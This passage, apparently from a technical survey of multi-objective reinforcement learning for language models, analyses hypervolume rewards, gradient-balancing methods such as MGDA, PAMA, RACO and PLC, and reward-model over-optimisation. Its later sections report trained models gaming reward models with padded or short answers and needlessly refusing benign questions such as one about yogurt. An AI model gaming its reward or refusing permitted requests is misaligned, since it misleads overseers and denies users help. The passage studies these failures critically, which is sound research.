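It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. Multiplying every reward by a factor c also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by c, so c cancels out of the advantages. Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. A hypervolume signal applied as such a factor therefore disappears, except for the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

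The signal survives if another term enters the reward before the division. The likeliest candidate is the KL penalty for leaving the base policy. If kᵢ is the log-probability ratio between the current and base policies for response i, the reward becomes

c rᵢ − βkᵢ = c × [ rᵢ − (β/c)kᵢ ]

The c outside the bracket cancels, but the c inside changes the strength of the KL penalty. With the paper's β of 0.001, values of c from 0.5 to 2 give penalty coefficients from 0.002 down to 0.0005. Hypervolume would then control how far the policy moves from the base policy. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of part of the reward, c cancels completely.

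The hypervolume runs seem to have included the token-level KL penalty in the reward, though the evidence is indirect. Lu and colleagues say that for their second method, which balances gradients, they leave this penalty out of each reward, and that settings they do not mention match the hypervolume experiments. If the hypervolume runs did include the penalty, the factor had some effect under GRPO, but probably a small one given the size of β.

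The minimum factor is 0.5 because, according to an appendix, zero rewards had made responses longer and less accurate, probably by letting an entropy penalty dominate the updates. This makes sense even for GRPO, since a factor of exactly zero gives every response the same reward, so all advantages are zero and only the other terms in the loss remain. Any factor clearly above zero would prevent this, so the appendix does not show that 0.5 and 2 have different effects.

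The other two algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO, normally do not divide by the standard deviation. REINFORCE scales each update by the reward, and RLOO first subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. For both, the factor works much like a learning rate that changes at every step. A useful control would apply the same factors in random order. If the results stayed the same, the benefit would come from the size of the updates and not from the hypervolume information.

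### Mixed results

Lu and colleagues tested three preference vectors. One emphasises accuracy, one weights all objectives equally, and the efficiency-focused one emphasises conciseness and clarity. The table gives the results for GRPO and RLOO, with the fixed-weight baseline first in each cell and the hypervolume-guided method second. Each number is an average over the undominated checkpoints, and shorter responses are better.

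| Algorithm and weights | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy-focused | 0.832 → 0.850 | 701 → 619 | 0.962 → 0.970 |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.832 → 0.825 | 687 → 683 | 0.935 → 0.955 |
| GRPO, efficiency-focused | 0.837 → 0.840 | 650 → 731 | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| RLOO, accuracy-focused | 0.827 → 0.829 | 677 → 813 | 0.965 → 0.940 |
| RLOO, balanced | 0.820 → 0.823 | 720 → 639 | 0.940 → 0.955 |
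| RLOO, efficiency-focused | 0.830 → 0.843 | 565 → 700 | 0.967 → 0.980 |

The method did better on all three objectives in two of these six comparisons. Accuracy rose in five, but by at most 1.8 percentage points. The test set is only part of the 500-problem Math500 dataset, and even with all 500 problems, an accuracy near 83% would have a standard error of 1.7 points. Under GRPO, responses became 82 tokens shorter with one preference vector and 81 tokens longer with another. If the factor does cancel, the GRPO rows compare a method with itself, and their differences show how much training runs vary by chance.

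REINFORCE gave the best results, improving all three objectives in both the accuracy-focused and efficiency-focused settings. In the balanced setting, it had larger factors and worse results. The researchers attribute this to overly aggressive updates, which would fit the idea that the factor acts as a learning rate. REINFORCE runs with identical settings also varied considerably in how fast they converged. The researchers ran each setting three times and reported the fastest run for both the baselines and their own method. This treats both sides equally, but readers can't see the spread they would need to judge the difference.

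The method also did little to speed up training. The average number of steps to reach the front fell from 66.5 to 64.0 with GRPO, but rose from 63.8 to 65.5 with REINFORCE and from 61.1 to 62.5 with RLOO. Lu and colleagues describe the gains as marginal, though the mean across the three algorithms rose by 0.2 steps. They report better trade-offs than the baseline on other maths problems and on a database coding task, but limited gains on two 8-billion-parameter models that lost accuracy whenever their responses became shorter.

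### Scoring each answer by its own hypervolume

Hypervolume can guide GRPO directly only if it differs between responses to the same prompt. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) introduces HVO, which builds hypervolume into the reward for each summary. UniEval, an automatic evaluator, scores each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Training on these scores alone made summary length collapse, so HVO adds a reward for conciseness.

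The hypervolume of a single point is the product of its scores above the reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), a summary that scores (0.9, 0.3) on two qualities has a hypervolume of 0.27, and one that scores (0.6, 0.6) has 0.36, although their equally weighted sums are the same. For the first summary, a small gain on the weaker quality adds three times as much hypervolume as an equal gain on the stronger one. Using each answer's hypervolume as its reward therefore favours balance within the answer, which a weighted sum of the separate scores cannot do, as the earlier example of a coin flip between two specialists showed. But this reward doesn't encourage a range of trade-offs across answers, because each answer's hypervolume doesn't depend on the others.

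Rescaling one quality and its reference value multiplies every summary's hypervolume by the same factor. GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. With a weighted sum, rescaling one reward can change the advantages. *APEX* reports that when image generators train on weighted sums, the rewards that vary most dominate the advantages, so it standardises each reward separately before applying the weights.

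HVO places the reference point slightly below the nadir, the point with the worst value on each objective. If those worst values come from the group of summaries being compared, the method can undervalue a summary with one weakness. Suppose the lowest scores in a group are 0.5 for three qualities and 0.8 for fluency, and the reference point is 0.01 below them. A summary that scores 0.95 on the three qualities and 0.80 on fluency has a hypervolume of 0.46³ × 0.01 ≈ 0.00097. One that scores 0.70 on the three qualities and 0.90 on fluency has a hypervolume of 0.21³ × 0.11 ≈ 0.00102. The second summary's hypervolume is larger, although it is 0.25 points worse on each of the three qualities and only 0.10 points better on fluency.

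### Rewarding what each answer adds to a set

In *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026) reward each answer for its contribution to a set of answers. The model writes code describing a digital circuit, and the objectives are low power use, short delay and small area. Designers often want several alternatives because the best compromise depends on the product.

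The prompt contains a specification and the circuits generated so far, with their measurements. The model then writes another circuit. A circuit that fails its functional tests gets a reward of 0, and one that passes gets

1 + hypervolume contribution

where the contribution is capped at 3. For each objective, the score is a known correct circuit's measurement divided by the new circuit's, so a score of 2 for delay means half the delay. A first circuit that matches the known one scores (1, 1, 1), contributes 1 and gets a reward of 2. A copy of it contributes nothing and gets 1. A circuit with half the delay but 25% more power and area scores (0.8, 2, 0.8). Its volume is 1.28, of which 0.64 overlaps with the first circuit, so its reward is 1.64. GRPO compares eight candidates for each prompt, and since their contributions differ, the signal does not cancel.

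After each round of training, the method adds the candidate with the largest contribution to the history, so the model practises with increasingly long lists, up to five circuits. At test time, it writes ten circuits one after another. Takeshita and colleagues divide the hypervolume of the result by that of the best points found by all methods together:

| Training | 3B model, first circuit | 3B model, ten circuits | 7B model, first circuit | 7B model, ten circuits |
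|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.1% | 19.1% | 23.1% | 38.4% |
| Tests and product of scores, no history | 10.4% | 18.0% | 23.5% | 37.8% |
| Tests only, with history | 15.5% | 19.2% | **28.4%** | 33.5% |
| Tests and product of scores, with history | 17.2% | 21.6% | 27.7% | 32.0% |
| Tests and hypervolume contribution, with history | **22.9%** | **32.4%** | 26.7% | **43.2%** |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison. Their rewards for a first circuit are the same apart from the cap, because a first circuit's contribution is the product of its three scores. The rewards differ once the history contains a circuit, because the product reward gives credit again for a copy of a good design. Models trained with the product reward often repeated one circuit throughout a trial. An explicit penalty for repetition reduced the copying but did not close the gap, so models seem to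 learn more from the contribution reward than just to avoid duplicates.

The 95% confidence intervals for the lead over the untrained models are 2.1 to 24.8 percentage points for the 3B model and 0.6 to 9.0 for the 7B model. These intervals cover variation between test problems and between trials, but not between training runs. Takeshita and colleagues also checked whether their own circuits had influenced the comparison by shaping the best-known front. Without those circuits in the reference set, their method still had the highest median score on both models.

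The advantage shrinks with more sampling. When the researchers pooled the circuits from 30 trials, the untrained 7B model performed about as well as the trained one. Training seems mainly to have helped that model find good circuits faster, and may not have extended the range of circuits it could produce. The evidence is also narrow, since the researchers trained the hypervolume models on 78 problems, selected because area and delay conflicted in them, and tested them on 45 problems from a single benchmark.

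This reward would be harder to apply to helpfulness and harmlessness. Circuit tools measure power, delay and area directly, but reward models make errors, so an answer whose score was too high by chance would appear to extend the front. The method also rewards answers at the extremes. If a model had already refused a dangerous request, a full answer would still be rewarded for its extra helpfulness, as long as its harmlessness score was above the reference point. Setting the reference point at the lowest acceptable harmlessness score would remove that reward.

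## What do methods that balance gradients guarantee?

Weighted sums and hypervolume both combine several rewards into one number before training computes a gradient. Gradient-balancing methods instead compute a gradient for each objective, the direction in parameter space that raises that objective fastest, and choose how to combine these gradients at every step. At best, they guarantee that training approaches a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once. Other policies can still dominate the policy at such a point. The theorems for language models also often establish less than they seem to.

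### The multiple-gradient descent algorithm

Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) in a 2009 research report. At each step, it looks for non-negative weights c₁, c₂, …, summing to one, that make the combined gradient

d = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + …

as short as possible, and then moves the parameters along d. With two gradients, the first weight is

c₁ = (‖g₂‖² − g₁·g₂) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

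or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. Here g₁·g₂ is the inner product, which is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the objectives' gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 2). The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the step direction d is (0.8, 0.4). For a small step, each objective gains about the learning rate times the inner product of its gradient with d, which is 0.8 for both. Equal weights would give the direction (0.5, 1), so the first objective would gain about 0.5 times the learning rate and the second about 2 times.

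The gains are equal because d is the shortest combination. Moving d slightly towards any gradient gᵢ cannot make it shorter, so gᵢ·d ≥ ‖d‖². Every objective therefore gains at least ‖d‖² times the learning rate, and those with positive weights gain exactly that much.

The same argument works when the gradients conflict. If they are (1, 0) and (−2, 1), an equally weighted sum gives the step (−0.5, 0.5), which makes the first objective worse. MGDA uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which give the step (0.1, 0.3) and improve both objectives by 0.1.

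The guarantee holds for small steps and exact gradients, but language model training uses noisy gradient estimates from mini-batches. The weights also depend on the reward scales. In the first example, doubling every score on the first objective would change the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each.

### Where MGDA stops

When the shortest combination of the gradients is zero, no direction improves every objective, so the point is Pareto-stationary. If every objective were a concave function of the parameters, such a point would be at least weakly Pareto-optimal. Neural network objectives generally aren't concave, so this guarantee doesn't hold. The set of achievable reward vectors is convex when policies can be random, but that doesn't restore the guarantee, because stationarity depends on how rewards change with the parameters.

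Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, give an example with two losses and no trade-off. Both losses are zero at (0, 1), and the second is zero everywhere on the unit circle. At (1, 0), the second loss has a zero gradient, so MGDA puts all the weight on it and stops. The first loss is still 2 there, so (0, 1) dominates this point. In their run from (0.8, −0.2), MGDA stalled near the circle, while minimizing an equally weighted sum reached the optimum in 1,201 steps.

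Language models can stall in a similar way when they rarely produce a good response. In the earlier example, a full answer scores (3, 0), a refusal scores (0, 2) and a third response scores (2, 1.8). Suppose the policy gives the full answer about 40% of the time, refuses about 60% of the time, and almost never gives the third response. Its average score is about (1.2, 1.2), so always giving the third response would be better on both objectives.

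However, a small step can do little except shift probability between the full answer and the refusal, which helps one objective and hurts the other. If the third response has a probability of 0.001 and the parameters are the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, the two gradients have lengths of about 1.0 and 0.7, but their shortest combination has a length of 0.0008, so training would barely change the policy.

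MGDA also finds a single point instead of a front. If the only possible responses are the full answer and the refusal, every mixture of the two is Pareto-stationary, so MGDA leaves the base policy unchanged whether it refuses 20% or 80% of the time. MGDA has no preference vector, and its result depends on where training starts. Running it from several starting points might produce several trade-offs, but the developer could not choose them in advance.

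### PAMA: reinforcing only shared improvements

MGDA needs one gradient per objective and the inner product of every pair. The inner products add little to the computation of an ordinary training step, which takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ operations for a model with ten billion parameters on 10,000 tokens. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, estimate that MGDA takes about 10¹² operations for ten objectives and a model of that size, and call this infeasible. Computing and storing ten gradients takes more resources than the inner products, though Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, later ran a related method with two objectives on an 8-billion-parameter model.

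He and Maghsudi's method, PAMA, avoids separate gradients by working with advantages, which measure how much better a response scored than expected. It sets negative advantages to zero and chooses the weights that make the combined advantage as small as possible. The solution is

A = min over i of max(Aᵢ, 0)

PAMA reinforces a response only if it is better than expected on every objective. For example, a response with advantages of 2 and 0.5 on two objectives gets 0.5, and one with advantages of 3 and −0.1 gets 0.

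Their theorem states that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point if rewards are bounded, gradients change smoothly, and the learning rate is small enough. The derivation leaves out the average over responses and treats the policy as a single number. This matters because MGDA chooses one set of weights for the whole gradient, while PAMA's formula, applied to each response, chooses a new set every time. Suppose the policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an average of (2.3, 0.58):

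| Response | Helpfulness advantage | Harmlessness advantage | PAMA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.70 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Refusal | −2.30 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Third response | −0.30 | 1.22 | 0 |

PAMA makes no update here, although moving 0.1 of probability from each of the first two responses to the third would raise the average to (2.4, 0.74), so it has stopped at a point that is not even Pareto-stationary.

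The proof has another gap. Its lower bound on each objective's improvement contains the difference between that objective's advantage and the smallest advantage. This difference can be zero, so the bound does not support the proof's conclusion that the updates must shrink.

In He and Maghsudi's experiments, GPT-2 (125 million parameters) wrote longer and more positive film reviews when trained with PAMA than with either baseline. Its average sentiment reward was 2.32 with PAMA, 1.62 with a fixed weighted sum, and 1.47 with MGDA-UB, an approximate version of MGDA.

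The results on LLaMA-2-7B were less clear. PAMA scored 0.44 for harmlessness, against −0.13 for the weighted sum and −0.28 for MGDA-UB. But training also rewarded long responses, and PAMA's length reward was only 3.1, against 5.4 for the weighted sum and 9.1 for MGDA-UB. None of the three methods dominated another, although He and Maghsudi describe PAMA as optimising both objectives effectively. Each LLaMA result comes from a single random seed.

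### Keeping the user's weights

Chen and colleagues start from a user's preference vector w, and give each objective its own DPO loss. Their method, RACO, builds on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a 2021 method for training one network on several tasks. RACO's version of CAGrad starts with the weighted gradient g₀ = Σ wᵢgᵢ. Within a distance of c‖g₀‖ from it, where c is between 0 and 1, it looks for the step whose worst-off objective gains the most. The solution is

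step = g₀ + c‖g₀‖ × G/‖G‖, with G = Σ pᵢgᵢ

The correction weights p sum to one and minimise G·g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖. Chen and colleagues found that the correction could put too much weight on an objective the user cared little about, so RACO caps each pᵢ at wᵢ before calculating G.

The table compares the rules on the conflicting gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1), with user weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and c = 0.8. Gains are shown before multiplying by the learning rate. CAGrad's correction weights are 0.51 and 0.49, and clipping reduces the second to 0.20.

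| Step | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| MGDA | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAGrad | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| RACO (clipped) | 0.57 | −0.63 |

The weighted-sum step makes the second objective worse, while CAGrad without clipping improves it. With clipping, the second objective gets worse again, although the step is longer than the weighted-sum step and gives up less of the second objective for each unit gained on the first. Clipping has no effect when c = 0.4. CAGrad then puts the whole correction on the second objective, so reducing that objective's weight from 1 to 0.2 changes only the length of G, which the formula divides out.

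RACO's convergence theorem assumes smooth losses, exact gradients and a small enough learning rate η. After T steps, the smallest squared gradient of the weighted loss so far is at most

2L_w(θ₀) / (η(1 − c²)T)

where L_w(θ₀) is the weighted loss at the start. Any point that training converges to is therefore stationary for the user's weighted loss, and so Pareto-stationary. Plain gradient descent on the weighted loss has the same guarantee, with a better bound because c = 0. At c = 0.8, RACO's bound is 2.8 times as large.

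A second theorem shows that for two objectives, clipping never makes the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss per step smaller and often makes it larger. In the table's example, the clipped step improves the weighted sum by 0.33 and the unclipped one by 0.15. Clipping speeds up progress on the user's weighted loss but does not protect the less-weighted objective. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not establish global Pareto optimality or cover the mini-batches used in practice. Because RACO sums DPO losses, its weights, like HyperDPO's, average annotators' preference rates instead of rewards.

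The experiments are more favourable than the theory. In the Reddit summary data, the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of the training pairs. RACO's fronts for quality and conciseness on this data lay outside those of two baselines for both models tested. These fronts were based on how well the models ranked existing summaries. RACO also had better fronts for quality and faithfulness, which judge models scored on newly written summaries.

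On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the two baselines on four models. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons. With equal weights, it won 47% to 71%, and three of the eight win rates were below 50%. The percentages are close to multiples of 1/166, which suggests about 166 test prompts or fewer. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about four points. Chen and colleagues tuned c separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8.

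### MGDA-Decoupled: estimating what remains to be learned

MGDA gives more weight to small gradients, but a gradient can be small because training has already finished with that objective. In the example with the unit circle, this is why MGDA stalled. Vári-Kakas and colleagues divide each gradient by its loss, find the weights that make the combination of these rescaled gradients shortest, and apply those weights to the original gradients:

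choose c to minimise ‖Σ cᵢgᵢ/Lᵢ‖, then step along Σ cᵢgᵢ

Loss divided by gradient length gives a rough estimate of the distance to an objective's optimum if the lowest possible loss is near zero. With gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 2) and losses of 1 and 4, the rescaled gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The weights become 0.2 and 0.8, the reverse of MGDA's.

MGDA's guarantee no longer holds if one set of gradients is used to choose the weights and another to take the step. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1) and the losses are 0.5 and 0.7. Dividing each gradient by its loss before choosing the weights gives 0.62 and 0.38. Applying these weights to the original gradients gives a step that gains 0.65 on the second objective but loses 0.14 on the first, although a step that improves both exists. A variant that divides each gradient by its length and steps along the shortest weighted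 average of the rescaled gradients keeps the guarantee.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues list no convergence theorem among their contributions and support their method with experiments. On the unit-circle problem, the method reached the optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for the length-normalised variant. They also trained Gemma-2-2b-it, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, on separate ratings of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-4o then compared the model's answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset.

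MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall win rate minus loss rate by 2.3 points over the starting model, and was the only method with a statistically significant improvement. However, it beat equal weights by only 0.3 to 0.7 points on the individual objectives, and the significance tests compared each method with the starting model, not with the other methods. On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the length-normalised variant did better on three of the four objectives. The four qualities also overlap a good deal, so they may conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

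### Pareto-Lenient Consensus: accepting temporary losses

Requiring each step to help every objective can prevent training from crossing a region where one objective gets worse before all of them improve. Tan and colleagues address this with Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), which reduces an objective's opposition to a response when the other objectives favour it. For objective k with advantage A_k, let S_k be the combined advantage of the other objectives, using the user's weights for them rescaled to length one. PLC calculates

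A = Σ w_k m_k A_k

m_k = 2σ(−S_k/τ) if A_k < 0 and S_k ≥ 0, and m_k = 1 otherwise

The temperature τ sets how quickly opposition fades as S_k grows. Suppose a response has a helpfulness advantage of 1 and a harmlessness advantage of −3, with equal weights. An ordinary weighted sum gives −1, which discourages the response. With τ = 0.5, PLC multiplies the harmlessness penalty by 0.24, which raises the total to 0.14 and encourages the response. The multiplier depends on the size of the helpfulness advantage, so a larger harmlessness loss doesn't change it. With two objectives, the user's weights don't change it either, because the only other objective's weight is always rescaled to 1.

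In the first of their two theorems, Tan and colleagues consider points where the weighted gradients for and against a change cancel. PLC still produces a non-zero update at these points, so training can leave a bad stationary point, but it can also leave a Pareto-optimal one. To show that leaving improves the weighted reward, they assume that the reward curves upwards in the direction favoured by the dominant objectives, which rules out stationary points that are already local maxima.

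The second theorem states that PLC's average update eventually comes arbitrarily close to zero, at a stationary point where the other objectives can gain little more at the expense of any one objective. Besides the usual assumptions about smoothness, noise and step sizes, the theorem requires the advantages to shrink to zero near the end of training, which normally doesn't happen if the policy still produces a mix of different responses.

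If the only options are the full answer and the refusal, with equal weights, τ = 0.5 and no KL penalty, a weighted sum would favour always giving the full answer. PLC converges to giving it about 63% of the time, where each full answer still has advantages of 1.1 and −0.7. The leniency never switches off, and the final policy is Pareto-optimal but doesn't maximise the user's weighted sum.

On Llama-3.1-8B, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, a language model judge gave PLC's answers an average of 7.49 out of ten, compared with 7.03 for GAPO, an earlier method based on MGDA. PLC also scored higher than GAPO, RiC and Rewarded Soups on both reward models. On BeaverTails, its hypervolume was about 32% higher than RiC's. Without the leniency rule, rewards levelled off at a lower value, which suggests that the rule contributes to the result.

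PLC is sensitive to τ, though. The humour and helpfulness rewards added up to 2.68 at τ = 0.01, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. The implementation details list τ = 0.5, which had the lowest total of the five values tested.

### Giving more weight to the larger gradient

Lu and colleagues also propose a gradient-based method, separate from their hypervolume-guided one, for developers who have no preference vector. It multiplies each reward's weight by a factor and then rescales the weights to sum to one:

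wᵢ ← wᵢ × exp(ηIᵢ/μ), with Iᵢ = gᵢ·(g₁ + g₂ + …)

Iᵢ is high when objective i has a large gradient or when improving it also improves the others. The learning rate η and the constant μ control how fast the weights change. For gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 2), I₁ is 1 and I₂ is 4. If the weights start equal and η/μ = 0.1, the new weights are 0.43 and 0.57, while MGDA would use 0.8 and 0.2.

Lu and colleagues take a large gradient as a sign that an objective can still improve a lot, whereas MGDA limits the influence of large gradients so that other objectives don't fall behind. Their rule does not protect an objective that is getting worse. For example, with gradients of (1, 0) and (−2, 1), an equally weighted step makes the first objective worse, and the rule then lowers that objective's weight.

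The theorem bounds the ratio between any two weights, assuming that rewards and gradients are bounded and that the step sizes η/μ have a finite sum ℓ. For K objectives whose gradients have norm at most C, the ratio can grow by a factor of at most exp(2KC²ℓ). With three objectives and C = ℓ = 1, that factor is about 403, so one objective could still dominate training. The theorem does not prove that the policy converges, or that the result is Pareto-optimal or even Pareto-stationary.

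Lu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with the same maths rewards as before. Each cell gives accuracy, tokens per response and clarity, averaged over the undominated checkpoints.

| Weighting | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, accuracy-focused | 0.836 / 831 / 0.948 | 0.764 / 1,375 / 0.830 | 0.815 / 1,100 / 0.905 |
| Fixed, balanced | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.760 / 1,336 / 0.850 | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 |
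| Fixed, efficiency-focused | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.755 / 1,361 / 0.825 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 |
| Gradient-based | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 |
| PAMA | 0.360 / 1,934 / 0.387 | 0.341 / 1,929 / 0.369 | 0.355 / 1,938 / 0.385 |

The gradient-based method beat all three fixed weightings on every measure with REINFORCE. With GRPO, it tied for the highest accuracy and produced shorter, clearer responses. With RLOO, the efficiency-focused weighting was one point more accurate than the gradient-based method. The gradient-based method also reached its Pareto front an average of 6.1 steps sooner, out of roughly 70 steps.

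The fixed weightings did better in Lu and colleagues' hypervolume experiments, which used a constant learning rate. In those experiments, GRPO with the efficiency-focused weighting nearly matched the gradient-based result on all three measures. Much of the gradient-based method's reported advantage with GRPO may therefore come from training settings that were poorly suited to the fixed weightings.

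PAMA's very low scores are weak evidence about the original method. Lu and colleagues had to write their own implementation because the code was not public. They also applied it to maths problems, whereas He and Maghsudi designed and tested PAMA for goals such as positive sentiment and longer text. The scores hardly differ between the three algorithms, which is consistent with the model barely changing during training. PAMA's rule could cause this, since a correct answer that is longer than usual gets no reinforcement.

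## Does a better front in reward scores mean better behaviour?

A better front shows that a method earned higher scores from particular reward models, which means better behaviour only as far as those scores track what people want. Lee et al. and Tan et al. score harmlessness and helpfulness with the same two reward models, both built on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model with under a billion parameters. When their results for a method agree, the reason may be that both contain the same scoring errors.

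The name of an objective can also be misleading. Both papers measure humour with the same classifier, which, according to Lee and colleagues, scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations. Their prompts describe humour to the model as keeping it brief, asking quick clarifying questions or adding playful asides. A model could therefore raise its humour score considerably by writing short answers that aren't funny.

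### Over-optimising a reward model

Training against an imperfect reward model usually helps at first, because responses with higher scores are mostly better. Later, the policy starts producing responses that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the examples of long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful and rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

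Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its choices, then optimised responses against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which too much optimisation could lower. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes, larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. But this set-up defines the gold model's choices as correct, so it cannot show what happens when annotators' choices differ from what users want.

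### Why the ends of a front are exposed

At the ends of a front, one reward model gets nearly all the weight, so the other can do little to offset its mistakes. Suppose a policy can give three responses, with these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Response | Reward model scores | True scores |
|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Padded answer | (1.0, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.3) |
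| Needless refusal | (0.2, 1.0) | (0.2, 0.7) |

Training on weighted sums produces the padded answer when the helpfulness weight is above 0.57, the refusal when it is below 0.375, and the careful answer in between. The three responses have a hypervolume of 0.64 in reward model scores, measured from (0, 0). In true scores, the careful answer dominates the other two and the hypervolume is 0.49. The padded answer and the refusal are on the plotted front only because of scoring errors, and every user would be at least as well off with the model that gives the careful answer.

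Policies at the ends of the front also tend to move further from the base policy. With a fixed KL coefficient β, the distance depends on how much the weighted reward varies between responses. Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of about −0.65 between their harmlessness and helpfulness scores, so much of the variation cancels when the two are weighted equally. If both rewards were normally distributed with equal spread and that correlation, their equally weighted average would have 17.5% of the variance of either reward alone. The best policy's KL divergence from the base policy would then be the variance divided by 2β², so it would be 5.7 times as large at the ends as in the middle.

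Random scoring errors complicate this argument. When the two rewards are weighted equally, independent errors keep 71% of their spread, while true scores with a correlation of −0.65 keep only 42%. Errors would then account for a larger share of the differences between responses in the middle of the front than at its ends. The ends, however, are most exposed to exploits that only one reward model scores highly.

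Lee and colleagues observed such an exploit on HH-RLHF. At weights that favoured harmlessness, the trained models refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but one held out of training gave them low scores. When held-out reward models did the scoring, the half of every method's front that favoured harmlessness got worse on both objectives. The problem did not appear on BeaverTails because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct, so the dataset is a poor test for needless refusals.

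Tan and colleagues print their model's answers, at six weightings, to a question about whether flight attendants need special training. The answers at weights from 0.1 to 0.7 are on topic. At 0.9, the model replies that it doesn't understand the question. The paper describes the answers as growing more detailed as the weight increases, but that isn't true of the answer at 0.9. A single prompt is weak evidence, but this failure also occurs at an end of the front.

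### Limiting how far the reward rises

One remedy is to find the point where a higher reward stops helping and hold the reward there. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method for this from Moskovitz and colleagues (2023). Developers first train without a KL penalty and plot the gold score against the reward to find that point. They then train again with a constraint that keeps the reward near it. The multiplier on the constraint can be negative, so training can push the reward back down if it overshoots.

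Developers would probably have to repeat the search at several weightings to protect a whole front, because the turning point for helpfulness may depend on how much weight harmlessness gets. They would also need a better judge than the reward model to find that turning point.

*Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains the policy to match the rewards of example responses instead of maximising them. On a summarisation task, the researchers traced a front between a reward model's score and brevity, and the examples' average rewards lay on it. Matching both rewards reduced a model-based measure of the difference from the examples to 0.30, compared with 0.76 without the length reward. The best DPO model, stopped early, reached 0.35. The method needs examples of the desired trade-off, so covering a front would require a separate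 set for each point.

Tan and colleagues tested a different kind of reward error by subtracting random penalties from the rewards of 30% of each training batch. Both PLC and a plain weighted sum then received lower rewards, but PLC stayed ahead. Over-optimisation comes from errors that consistently make some bad responses look good, so robustness to random penalties is little evidence of robustness to over-optimisation.

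### Scoring the same answers with other reward models

Lee and colleagues ran a held-out test on a whole front. They took the answers each method had already produced for harmlessness and helpfulness and rescored them with one new reward model per objective. Since the answers stayed the same, any change in the ranking came from the change of reward models.

MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this gap to RiC's design, which teaches the model to reproduce target scores from specific reward models. They also consider the BeaverTails comparison cleaner because of the needless refusals on HH-RLHF.

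This is good evidence that MAESTRO's lead does not depend on one pair of scorers. However, the paper shows the result only in plots, so we cannot tell how much of the lead remained. A new reward model can also share the old one's errors. If both give long answers higher scores, a method that pads its answers will stay ahead under either. The test also left out humour, although MAESTRO's hypervolume lead was larger on humour and helpfulness than on harmlessness and helpfulness.

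Changing the scorer can remove the front. This happened when Lee and colleagues replaced their summary-quality model. Scores from the old and new quality models both had a rank correlation of about −0.19 with the faithfulness scores, so no one could have used this correlation to predict which model would produce a front.

### Language model judges

Tan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, to rate answers to 500 prompts from 0 to 10. They compared PLC, GAPO, RiC, Rewarded Soups and two specialists, each trained on a single reward. For the 8-billion-parameter versions, DeepSeek's ratings and the reward model's scores agreed on which model was more helpful in 13 of the 15 pairs. They agreed on harmlessness in only nine pairs, when chance alone would give seven or eight. The counts were the same for the 1-billion-parameter versions.

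PLC led under both kinds of scoring, but the order below it changed. On the 8-billion-parameter models, the helpfulness specialist scored 7.13 with the judge, second to PLC and ahead of every multi-objective baseline. Under the reward models, its average score was lower than those of GAPO and RiC.

The harmlessness specialist shows the clearest reversal. It scored 1.12 for harmlessness on the reward model, compared with 0.18 for PLC, but the judge gave it 8.71 and PLC 9.28. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference in the judge's scores is about 0.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When a user asked how to quiet annoying children on a flight, the specialist only repeated the question.

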